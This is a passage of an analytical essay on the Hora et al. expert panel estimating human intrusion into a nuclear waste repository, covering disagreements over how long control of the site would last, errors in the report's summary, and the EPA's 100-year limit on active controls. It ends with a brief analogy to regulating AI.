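Organisers would have to keep each expert's answers together. The member of the Southwest team who was most worried about intrusion also thought the most dangerous future was unusually likely. Averaging the team's answers to each question and then multiplying the averages gave a total of 8.0%, while averaging the members' own totals gave 8.5%. The gap is small here but could be much larger in a tree with more branches.

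### How long control of the site would last

The experts disagreed most sharply about whether anyone would still be guarding the repository.

| Who gave the estimate | What had to last | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three members of Washington A | Active control of the site, if today's growth continues | 6% after 100 years, 0.4% after 200 |
| The fourth member | The same | 95% after 100 years, 90% after 200 |
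| Southwest | US political control of the area | 0.1% over 10,000 years |
| Washington B | Prudent and effective government control | 80% in the first 200 years, 33% after that |

The members of Washington A answered the same question, but their estimates for the 200-year mark differ by a factor of more than 200. The four estimates would average about 23%, a figure none of the members believed. Instead of averaging, Hora and colleagues reported the minority view separately, with the reason for it. The fourth member thought that lasting control would take great effort and might harm people and society, but saw it as almost the only way to prevent an intrusion.

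The other two rows differ partly because the teams judged different things. If New Mexico joined another country, US control would end, but the new government might guard the site just as well. An AI survey that asked whether an agency would "last" could be ambiguous in the same way.

Even careful elicitation can distort an answer. The three pessimists wanted their curve to show a chance of about 3% after 200 years. The specialist questioning them fitted a curve that halved every 25 years, which gives 0.4%, and considered this close enough. The team later had a chance to correct the results and did not object.

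### What a written record makes possible

Hora and colleagues printed all four teams' reports, along with tables of probabilities and many of the calculations, so readers can check the reasoning and find mistakes.

Washington B gave a 34% chance that people would drill for gas in the area within 200 years of the repository's closure, and a 20% chance that the government would fail to keep them off the site. The main table correctly lists the product, 6.8%. But the average number of boreholes in the text is based on 27.2%, which is 34% times the 80% chance that the government would keep control. This raises the average from 0.14 to 0.54 boreholes per square mile. The executive summary's figure of 0.93 boreholes over a longer period appears to include the same mistake.

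The summary also misleadingly says that two teams' probabilities of intrusion ranged from 0.95% to 7%. Those figures are for single branches of their trees, and the totals were about 8% for Southwest and 41% for Washington A. As with the Millennium Project's report, someone who read only the summary would be misled, but here the same document contains the details needed to correct it.

The experts' written reasons also contained ideas that a rating could not express. The Boston team judged archaeologists fifty times more likely to dig into the repository if a legend about it survived than if everyone had forgotten it. Two of the four teams recommended considering leaving the site unmarked, because a monument might attract curious people. Hora and colleagues thought such qualitative findings were perhaps the panel's most valuable contribution.

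### Why the estimates remain untested

The detail makes the estimates easier to understand and criticise, but no one has compared them with what happened, and even the near-term figures cover the first 200 years after the repository closes. Hora and colleagues did check the Southwest members' calculated totals against their first guesses. The two mostly agreed, which shows only that the members were consistent. Hora and colleagues acknowledged that the totals may have matched the guesses because the members had already been thinking in terms of the same futures.

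A tree can also leave out the future that matters. Hora and colleagues wrote that it was unreasonable to assume humans could conceive of all possible future societies. The four teams chose different futures, and two estimated the chance of an intrusion while the other two estimated the number of intrusions. The researchers therefore refused to combine the results into one number. That was honest, but planners could not tell whether 8% or 41% was closer to the truth, and seed questions would not have settled it.

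### The regulator's limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule *Active institutional controls*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets safety calculations count on active control of the site for at most 100 years after disposal, so the agency did not have to decide which expert was right about the guards. The rule allows more confidence in the first century than the three pessimists had, but none after that, regardless of the optimist's view.

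Safety calculations can't rely on active control of the disposal sites after the first century, even though EPA guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile commits the federal government to keeping ownership of them. The calculations can give credit to markers and records for longer, because these don't need guards. The rule quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) limits this credit to several hundred years and forbids planners to assume that markers will prevent all intrusion.

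An AI regulator could take the same approach without knowing how well an inspectorate would work. It could require a company to show that its most dangerous models would stay secure even if the inspectors lost their funding. But the nuclear rule is practical because the salt provides most of the containment. Earlier calculations had found that radioactive material would stay inside an undisturbed repository for 50,000 years. A treaty on AI chips has no equivalent of the salt, so it would depend much more on the institution.
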